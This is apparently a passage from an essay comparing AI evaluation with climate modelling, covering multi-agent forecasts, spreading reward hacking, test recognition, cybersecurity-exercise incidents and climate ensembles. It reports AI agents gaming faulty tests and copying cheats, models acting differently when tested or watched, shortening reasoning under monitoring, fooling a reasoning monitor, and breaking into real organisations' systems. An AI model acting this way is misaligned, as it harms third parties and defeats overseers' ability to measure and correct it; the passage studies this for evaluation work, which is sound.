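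These results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. Nobody has checked whether rewording the gun post would change the unusual response to it. Deployed agents also remember earlier exchanges and read what their contacts wrote, and their contacts often know each other. The number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, so covering every case up to 1,000 contacts, at 200 queries per case, would take about 100 million queries per post. Once made, though, the measurements apply to any network whose agents have numbers of contacts within the measured range.

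### Better individual predictions, worse group forecasts

An evaluator who can't measure every case might fit a formula to recorded decisions. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this with 9,455 of the published simulations behind *Physics of Agents*. In each simulation, 32 agents said over eight rounds whether they agreed with a statement, and saw the views of the agents they were linked to. Itkin fitted simple formulas that give each agent's probability of agreeing in the next round. The individual score tests a formula with the recorded opinions as inputs, like an offline test. For the group score, the formula starts from the recorded first round and generates every later opinion itself, like a coupled run.

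Adding the neighbours' opinions to a formula improved the individual score in all 16 combinations of model, type of question and test conditions. It also improved the group forecast on average for new questions, but this gain was uncertain when the network also changed. Adding past opinions improved the individual score in 15 of the 16 combinations but had no clear effect on the group forecast.

In one case, for a Llama model answering subjective questions on an unfamiliar network, the two scores moved in opposite directions:

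| What the formula uses | Individual error (log loss) | Error in the share of agents agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 9 points |
| Also the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 21 points |
| Also the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 27 points |

Itkin chose this case after seeing the results because the reversal was so clear. It therefore shows that such a reversal can happen, but is weak evidence of how often reversals occur.

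A formula that predicts individual agents better can predict the group worse. Suppose one formula gets every agent's chance of agreeing wrong by 5 percentage points, too high for half the agents and too low for the other half. These errors cancel in its forecast for the group after one round. Another formula is wrong by only 2 points, but always too high, so its group forecast is also 2 points too high. In later rounds of that forecast, the agents respond to a group that already agrees too much.

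Accurate predictions of individual agents guarantee little about the accuracy of a group forecast. If D is the total error in the formula's probabilities, added up over all agents and rounds, its forecast of the share of agents that agree can be off by at most √(D/2). With 32 agents, eight rounds and an error of 0.001 per decision, D is 0.256 and the limit is 36 percentage points. Improving the individual predictions lowers this limit, but the actual error can still increase while staying within it. D also includes the error from ignoring any tendency of agents to change their minds together, which a formula for one agent at a time leaves out.

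Itkin fixed the formulas, then collected new simulations on 24 more statements. Earlier results had suggested that past opinions made forecasts worse for a Gemma model and better for a Qwen model. The new data did not confirm this for forecasts from the first round. Past opinions did improve Qwen forecasts made after three observed rounds. But a network-based formula adjusted to those rounds had about eleven times the squared error of a much simpler formula, which used only how often agents had kept or changed their opinions in the same rounds. An evaluator should therefore compare any group forecast with a simple one based on the same data.

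### Cheap substitutes for agent societies

Two months earlier, Itkin (2026) had asked in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* when a fitted formula can replace the agents in a large simulation. The method collects a few hundred to a few thousand answers from a language model, fits a formula with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers to them, and runs any number of copies of the formula on a laptop. It forecasts the whole society by treating everyone as an average agent.

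Itkin argues that the accuracy of this shortcut depends mainly on what each agent sees. If all the agents react to the same inflation rate, their individual differences average out, and using a hundred times as many agents cuts the error to a tenth. If each community sees its own version of the news, adding agents to the same communities doesn't help, because everyone in a community is misled together. If agents see only their neighbours, the error depends on the structure of the network. These predictions mostly held in tests with a response fitted to the language model DeepSeek.

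A separate error arises when agents respond non-linearly to a signal that varies between them, because their average response can differ from the response to the average signal. A climate model has the same problem when it applies a non-linear cloud formula to the average of a grid box. In one simulated economy, DeepSeek's decisions on whether to work levelled off at high values of the signal. When each agent saw a slightly different signal, this error was 0.018, however many agents there were. The decisions on how much to spend were nearly linear, so their error kept falling as the population grew.

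The same economy shows why an evaluator should check that a group result depends on the agents' behaviour. Its developers had reported a realistic correlation of −0.92 between unemployment and output. Itkin replaced the agents with coin flips and got −1.00, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. The link between unemployment and inflation did depend on behaviour. With DeepSeek, the correlation was −0.43 without step-by-step reasoning and −0.73 with it, so a response measured under one prompt may not apply under another.

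When Itkin gave GPT-4o a list of other agents' opinions, the model followed a narrow majority less reliably as the list grew, and groups of more than about 900 agents could no longer reach agreement. Adding the totals to the prompt removed the decline. Groups of agents may therefore behave differently on a platform that shows them totals than on one that shows them a list.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reduce the computation needed while keeping more of the model's own reasoning. They ask a language model to write a strategy for a game and turn it into a program, then let the programs play in groups of up to 256. In one game, each player can keep a unit of money or pay it into a fund, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. A player who contributes gets back half of that unit in a group of 4 but about 0.03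 of it in a group of 64, so the incentive to keep the money is stronger in the larger group.

The team then simulated users who copied the strategies of more successful users. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up with little. The strategies themselves had not changed, so an evaluator who tested only groups of 4 could have missed this.

Language-model agents can match the behaviour of a human group without behaving like the individuals in it. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared nine language models with people who had played a repeated cooperation game on a network. The closest model, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. But its agents varied much less than the people did, and they reacted differently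 from people to their neighbours' choices. The team had also chosen this model because it matched the group results, so those results could no longer serve as an independent test. As with a tuned climate model, a match that comes from the wrong underlying behaviour may not hold when conditions change.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in groups of agents, a more direct safety concern. *Reward hacking* means passing an automatic check by exploiting a fault in it. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special code to pass a test and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly. Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

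When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. This increase came mostly from a sentence in the team instructions, not from working in a team. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

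The record itself had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents in a team work on the same problem, so some of that gap could come from problems that invite cheating. Vaid ruled this out as the main explanation by planting the same cheats in some records and leaving them out of others. One of these experiments in effect measures part of a response function:

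| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat accounted for most of the difference. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in this situation and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Related models may behave differently, since in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

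Cheats still influenced other agents after being caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted anything. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

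The effect could also persist after the record was cleared. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the conversation itself, which a test of separate decisions would leave out.

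Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest work, and no labels showed what the system had accepted. On one problem, without warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the remaining agents cheated in any round.

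That difference shows how hard it would be to forecast these networks from tests of one agent. In the warning experiment, a single unlabelled cheat among six teammates led 76% of agents to cheat. An evaluator who applied that rate to the networks would have overestimated cheating on one problem and been completely wrong about the other. The experiments also used only programming problems, each with a single faulty test. In most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often such an outbreak would start by itself.

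Bad behaviour also seems to have spread between agents outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how cheating spread among research agents through a shared library of accepted proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so nobody knows how much of their behaviour came from the others. Vaid's planted cheats avoid this problem because it is random which agents see them.

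### When a test of one agent is enough

Measurements of a single agent are enough to predict a group's behaviour when the agent's decision depends on a few things the evaluator can vary, and the evaluator knows roughly how the agents are connected. An agent that sees a count of shares and answers yes or no meets the first condition. The measurements must cover the situations that will arise in deployment, including rare ones that affect many other agents, such as when an agent has 150 contacts. The forecast should also be for conditions well away from a tipping point.

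The list grows quickly in realistic work. For Vaid's agents, it includes the problem, the label on the cheat, the number of cheats and the number of warnings. Three labels, four cheat counts and three warning counts make 36 combinations. With 84 agents for each combination, that is about 3,000 runs for one model on one set of problems.

Group tests are necessary when agents produce inputs that the evaluator would not have thought of. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Testing single agents with only the experimenters' examples would have greatly underestimated the spread. Agents that keep notes, edit shared files or carry on long conversations also need group tests, because their responses depend on what has already happened.

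The two kinds of test are most useful together. An evaluator can measure single agents, forecast how a modest group will behave, and then run the group and record what each agent saw. If the forecast fails, giving the recorded inputs to fresh agents one at a time helps find the reason. If the fresh agents behave differently from those in the group, the forecast probably left out memory or some other part of the agents' history. If they behave the same way, the fault is more likely in the formula fitted to the single-agent tests or in the assumptions about the network. Baumann and Starnini suggest refining the response function, first by using a separate one for each type of agent and then by making it depend on the agent's history, until the forecast matches the group's behaviour.

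One group run is a single observation, however many agents it contains, because the agents all influence one another. If an outbreak occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will include none, and an evaluator needs 59 runs without an outbreak to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

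## Models that recognise tests and users who adapt

Climate modellers take for granted that clouds behave the same whether or not a satellite is passing overhead, and that the physics governing them will still hold in 2100. AI evaluators can't assume either kind of stability. A language model receives a test as text, and something in that text may reveal that it is a test. Developers also replace their models every few months, and they shape each new one partly by what users liked about the last.

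### Recognising a test

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both people and models found tests of agents easier to spot than tests made of ordinary chats.

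By late 2026, models in some evaluations routinely suspected that they were being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

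The 96% doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes tests from real work. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% by this count but do no better than guessing on the task Needham and colleagues set. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a narrower figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026), describes the method. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus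 5. Anthropic and AISI used different tests and counted different things, so their figures don't conflict.

The average rate of suspicion can hide large differences between tests. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the rate was about 29% across Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that it rose sharply in tests of resistance to shutdown and of work with little supervision, which are the tests whose results an evaluator would most like to trust.

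### Behaving differently because of it

Recognising a test does not spoil a forecast if the model would have behaved the same way without recognising it. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this consistency and allows the model to mention that it suspects a test. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Even the 43% does not show the direction, since a model that suspects a test might take more care or decide that nothing it does matters.

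Another blogger, peralice (2026), tested the effect on behaviour directly in a small experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice told the model in one opening line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% but hardly affected Fable 5.1.

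To see how this could affect a forecast, suppose that both models recognise 90% of tests and mistake 5% of real tasks for tests. Suppose also that suspecting a test changes their behaviour in the same way the added line did.

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating without the line | 57% | 34% |
| Cheating with the line | 53% | 7% |
| Rate an evaluator would measure | 53% | 10% |
| Rate in real use | 57% | 33% |

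In this example, the two models recognise tests equally well, but the evaluator's figure is nearly right for one and less than a third of the true value for the other. Knowing how often a model suspects a test is therefore not enough to correct a forecast.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns one line added to one task. Telling a model about a test may also have a different effect from letting it work this out. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, then 34% is itself too low.

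The rest of the post gives some reason to take the result seriously. On tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did exploit flaws in the grading of an ordinary programming task. peralice had the impression that it lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and that the big improvement was limited to more distinguishable kinds of cheating.

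Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of test-awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary, reports that when Anthropic did this in Mythos Preview, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its rate of deception changed little. An evaluator would therefore need a separate correction for each kind of misbehaviour. The intervention might also disturb other things in the model, which would make those corrections approximate.

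Knowing that it is being monitored can affect a model's behaviour as much as knowing that it is being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Shorter reasoning makes a model's awareness harder to measure, because evaluators often look for signs of it there.

This makes some reassuring results hard to interpret. UK AISI looked for spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research and found none, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. The usual upper limit of 3/n on the failure probability, after n tests without a failure, applies only if that probability is the same outside the test.

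### When a test reaches the real world

Several times in 2026, AI tests had effects outside the test, which evaluators tend to assume won't happen. Climate modellers don't face this problem when they simulate 1,300 ppm of carbon dioxide, because the simulation adds none to the air.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. The same outside partner built all the exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They searched for the exercise's solution and treated real systems as part of the exercise.

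In these incidents, models acted harmfully towards real systems while treating them as part of an exercise. A model that is less cautious when it believes it is in a simulation will be dangerous whenever it mistakes real work for one. Evaluators usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave well because it recognises a test, which makes the forecast too optimistic.

At first Anthropic accepted roughly that explanation. The models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated, so the company attributed the incidents mainly to an operational fault. By September, it had withdrawn this account. It had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.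 Separate copies of the model, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, were also much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to go ahead. It went ahead much less often in reruns that included hints to the contrary. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns. A single count of "runs in which the model thought it was in a simulation" would have lumped these cases together.

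In a separate incident, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, as was its normal practice at the time, rather than through a configuration mistake. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

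They therefore advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated. This seems right, given how poorly those descriptions matched the evidence, but it doesn't give an evaluator the rate of harmful behaviour in real use. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

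Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. But models may recognise that evaluation as a test too.

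Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of any of this. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Models may behave differently when a task is impossible. In another accidentally unsolvable test, UK AISI saw a model run code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. An evaluator who had only seen models attempt solvable exercises would have had little basis for predicting either case.

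It is also hard to turn the incidents into a rate. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven runs in all. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a meaningless number, because most of those transcripts came from runs that were nothing like the incidents. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which a model had a hard security task and an unintended open connection. The seven runs are also not independent failures, because they share a partner and a type of mistake, and four of them attacked the same target.

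A grader may make the same mistake as the model it grades. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. As with the graders in the replay study, comparing a forecast with real use would not reveal this error if the same monitor produced the figures for both.

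### Users who reward flattery

People respond to climate forecasts, and some may cut their emissions because of them, but their responses don't change the physics of clouds. AI developers, however, change their models in response to what users like, and in April 2025 this produced a well-documented failure.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

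Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations had shown no serious problem, and the small share of users who tried the update in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and OpenAI released the update. None of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and this was part of the cause, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Other changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

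The trial with users was a weak check because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. Suppose people approve of 70% of frank replies and 75% of flattering ones. Training on approval then pushes the model towards flattery, and a trial that measures approval will show an improvement of up to five percentage points. In much the same way, a climate model tuned to past warming will match past warming. A better trial would have measured something that flattery could not improve, such as whether the model still pointed out an error in a plan the user was proud of.

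OpenAI wrote that users had also changed, and were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier. Flattery does little damage when someone wants a table reformatted, but it can do a great deal when they are deciding whether to stop taking medication. Use had therefore shifted towards the conversations where flattery mattered most, while the model was getting worse at them.

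Replaying old conversations might have revealed the flattery if someone had thought to grade it. But a replay leaves out feedback, which here also runs through training. Users reward a reply, developers train on the reward, and users then send the next model different requests. Each round takes as long as releasing a new model.

Developers can also overcorrect. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or lecture the user too much. An evaluator who measured only sycophancy would have missed the increase in these replies.

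### A new response function with each release

Because physical laws are fixed, a climate modeller can check a formula against the last ice age and then use it for the next century. The nearest equivalent for an evaluator is to learn from one release how test results relate to real use, then apply that relation to the next release. This isn't guaranteed to work, because the next release may have a different response function.

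In practice, successive models are often similar. AISI ran five models through 475 evaluation runs each and counted how often they cheated, according to the newsletter scenarica. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points between identical models, so neither pair shows a clear difference. In the ChatGPT study, a forecast of no change scored slightly better than the simulation, which also suggests that successive models are often similar.

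This similarity is plausible, since a company tends to reuse its data and training methods. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses experience with earlier models as one argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models. It also acknowledges that relevant behaviour might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. After the security incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low.

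There are also clear exceptions. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differed by about 50 percentage points in the recreated security incident. Two models with the same overall cheating rate may also cheat on quite different tasks.

New tools and skills also make prediction harder. Tests of a model that can't browse the web would have given no rate for calculator hacking, because the model couldn't pretend that a calculation was a search. A more capable model can also do more damage at the same failure rate. Mythos 5.1, for example, did at least as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity skill, so its lower rate of harmful actions doesn't by itself show that expected harm fell proportionately.

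An evaluator can check whether an old calibration still works by making the same controlled change in tests of the old and new models. The comparison should include how strongly each model reacts to the change as well as its average score, as the two Fable models show. Fable 5.1 cheated about 1.08 times as often without the line about a benchmark as with it. Applying that ratio to Fable 5.2's 7% cheating rate with the line would have predicted about 7.5% without it, but the measured rate was 34%.

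Forecasts of earlier releases provide another check. If they were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the latest forecast was too low by a factor of five in several categories, then the old error range no longer describes the new model. A change in which tasks cause most failures would also be a warning, even if the overall failure rate stayed the same. If the model has a new tool, no statistical test is needed to show that the old calibration doesn't cover it, because that calibration contains no data about the tool.

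Gradual changes are harder to catch. With 475 runs per model, two cheating rates near 13% have to differ by more than four percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. An evaluator would need about 2,200 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 16%. Version numbers are a poor guide to when such a check is worth the expense, since Fable's response to the word "benchmark" changed between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

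## Choosing between more realistic tests and more tests

Repeating thousands of checks for every release uses money that an evaluator could spend on longer, more realistic tests. Climate modellers have the same problem with computing time, and they have disagreed for years about whether to use it for one very detailed simulation or many coarser ones.

### One fine simulation or a thousand coarse ones

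Supporters of finer grids want to stop approximating thunderstorms. With grid points about 1 km apart, a model can compute a storm's main rising currents instead of relying on a formula with a doubtful entrainment rate. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) argues that modellers need this to link the planet's flows of energy and water. A finer grid also includes coasts, mountains and small islands that disappear inside a 100 km cell. People who plan flood defences need forecasts at that finer scale.

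Schneider and colleagues prefer moderate resolution, better formulas and many runs, mainly because finer grids need so much more computation. Going from 15 km to 1.5 km multiplies the computation by 1,000. It raises the share of the energy in vertical air motions that the grid can capture from 7% to 43%, so formulas still have to represent the rest, including the motions that form low clouds. Schneider, Behera and colleagues point out in *Harnessing AI and computing to advance climate modelling and prediction* (2023) that 1,000 simulations at 10 km take as much computation as one at 1 km. They think modellers need roughly 1,000 runs to tune the formulas, measure the uncertainty and cover the range of possible outcomes.

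Balaji and colleagues set a target of 100 runs of 100 years, or 10,000 simulated years. In 2022 they thought the largest computers could complete perhaps 10 runs of 10 years with kilometre-scale models, a hundredth of that total. Gavin Schmidt (2022), in *Mmm-k scale climate models*, estimated that if computing improved at its usual pace, such models would not become standard before about 2080. A centre that wanted one sooner would have to give up other work, such as runs with varied parameters and simulations of ancient climates.

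By 2025, the largest computers had roughly reached the level that Balaji and colleagues described. Klocke and colleagues ran the atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon cycle together at 1.25 km, and simulated 145.7 days for each day of computing on 20,480 graphics chips. At that speed, ten runs of ten years would take about eight months, and a hundred runs of a hundred years would take nearly 69 years.

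Simulations on slightly coarser grids have become much more practical. Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon (2026), in *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*, simulated the atmosphere from 1976 to 2099 at 2.6 km. This took about 2% of the yearly computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service. At that rate, 10,000 simulated years would take about 1.6 times the annual budget, a load several centres could share. But the model takes its sea temperatures from a coarser model instead of simulating the ocean, so its global warming largely follows the coarser model's.

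A single run also can't show how uncertain its results are, as Saint-Martin and colleagues acknowledge. They say it would have been more efficient to simulate only 20 years at a chosen level of warming and to vary the sea temperatures. They ran the full period so that others could compare it with existing French projections. Timings in Geoffroy and Saint-Martin (2025), *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2*, imply that the same amount of computing would have been enough for about 80 of these 20-year runs at 12.6 km, or 560 at 25 km.

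### What a finer grid improves

Finer models do better on some measures. Saint-Martin and colleagues compare the 2.6 km simulation with 40 conventional models on temperature, rainfall, cloud, radiation and wind, and find it among the best. It also shows rainfall changes over small islands that the coarser model supplying its sea temperatures can hardly represent.

Simulations of low cloud have improved much less. Balaji and colleagues compare conventional, coarser models with an early set of global kilometre-scale models over part of the South Atlantic. The finer models were closer to the observed water vapour and outgoing infrared radiation, but their results for low cloud and reflected sunlight differed from one another as widely as the coarser models' results did. Other researchers traced these differences to the way each model treats turbulence near the surface. The fine simulations lasted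 only 40 days, which was too short to show how the clouds would respond to warming.

Geoffroy and Saint-Martin still use a formula for low cloud at a grid spacing of 2.6 km. They also found that their model needed some contribution from its convection formula to get the average climate right, although weakening that formula improved the simulated variability. The formulas are still needed partly because the smallest features a model represents well are 4 to 10 times as wide as its grid spacing, or 10 to 26 km on this grid.

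It is even less clear that finer grids will narrow the range of climate sensitivity. According to *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026), 40 years of ever-larger simulations have not reduced the models' disagreement about it. *ICON Simulations Suggest Model-Dependent Cloud Feedbacks in Global Storm-Resolving Models* compares three fine-grid models in a world with warmer seas and suggests that the cloud feedback depends on the model. Even within one model, ICON, the effect of resolution seems unsettled. *More positive climate feedback with higher resolution* (Schmidt, Toda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feedback changes with grid spacing, while a talk listed in a 2026 workshop report by CMIP, the model comparison project, describes ICON's feedbacks as consistent across resolutions.

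Gavin Schmidt had expected finer grids to help little here. Most of the differences in sensitivity between models come from the formation of droplets and ice crystals, which a 1 km model still has to approximate. The limit on ice crystals in CESM2 was an error in this kind of approximation.

The better choice therefore depends on the question. A fine grid may be essential for predicting rainfall on a small island, but many varied runs are more useful for estimating the range of possible global warming. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard warn in *Climate Models for Guiding Action* that detail can make a model look suitable for a purpose it doesn't serve. They call this *pseudo-detail*. For example, a model may show the Great Lakes on its map without correctly calculating how they affect nearby rain and snow.

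### How climate scientists estimate what they don't know

Climate scientists use several kinds of *ensemble*, or group of related simulations, because each measures a different source of uncertainty. About ten runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions show how much of a result is due to chance weather. Runs with varied parameters, like the 262 that Duffy and colleagues made, show how much depends on tuning. Comparing different models shows some of the effect of errors in model structure.

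Climate modellers then check their models against other evidence. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) propose a standard set of checks in *ClimateBench v2.0*. A model first has to conserve energy and water closely enough and get some well-understood processes right. It then has to reproduce three past climates, from 127,000, 21,000 and 6,000 years ago, and observations made since 2015. Developers tuned the current generation of models to earlier data, so the last decade is a fairly independent test.

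That decade is useful because it helps to distinguish high sensitivity from strong aerosol cooling. Watson-Parris and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated climate whose future they knew. Their forecasts of warming by 2050 spanned almost 1 °C when they used temperatures up to 2014. Adding 2015–2025 halved the variance, narrowing the range by about 30%. Forecasting the real climate is harder, since the demonstration used only global temperature and simplified uncertainties.

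Agreement between models is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Balaji and colleagues count 114 models from 44 institutions, and some of them share code. If they also share a mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. A standard formula gives the number of independent models that would be worth as much as N related ones:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 3. If each model's estimate of sensitivity is typically wrong by 1 °C, the average of 30 independent models would be wrong by about 0.18 °C. With a correlation of 0.3, the error would be about 0.57 °C, and adding 70 more models would reduce it only to 0.55 °C.

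Shared training data can have the same effect as shared code. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI models of the atmosphere with five conventional ones. All the AI models had learned from the same reconstruction of past weather. Their temperatures over land varied less from model to model, with a variance of 0.73 compared with 2.18 for the conventional models. With the sea 2 °C warmer, one AI model even cooled much of the land, and the variance among the AI models rose to 1.42. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.78 to 1.70, but the shared data clearly did less to keep the models in agreement outside the conditions they had learned from.

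In the familiar climate, the AI models' agreement was partly justified, because they had smaller average errors than the conventional models. But their combined range was still too narrow for the observed record, while the conventional models' range was too wide.

In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5 °C, but many models fell outside that range. One of them, CESM2, had a sensitivity of 5.1 °C, just above the range. A simple average over all the models would have given the implausible ones the same weight as the rest.

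The IPCC instead used observations to constrain its estimates of future warming. It also used emulators, very simple models of the whole climate whose sensitivity it could adjust to match the evidence. Balaji and colleagues note that emulators are typically millions of times faster than full models but may combine results in physically inconsistent ways. The IPCC's approach still seems better than counting models, because the evidence from past climates and observed warming does not depend on how many centres share a formula.

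### A few long tasks or many short prompts

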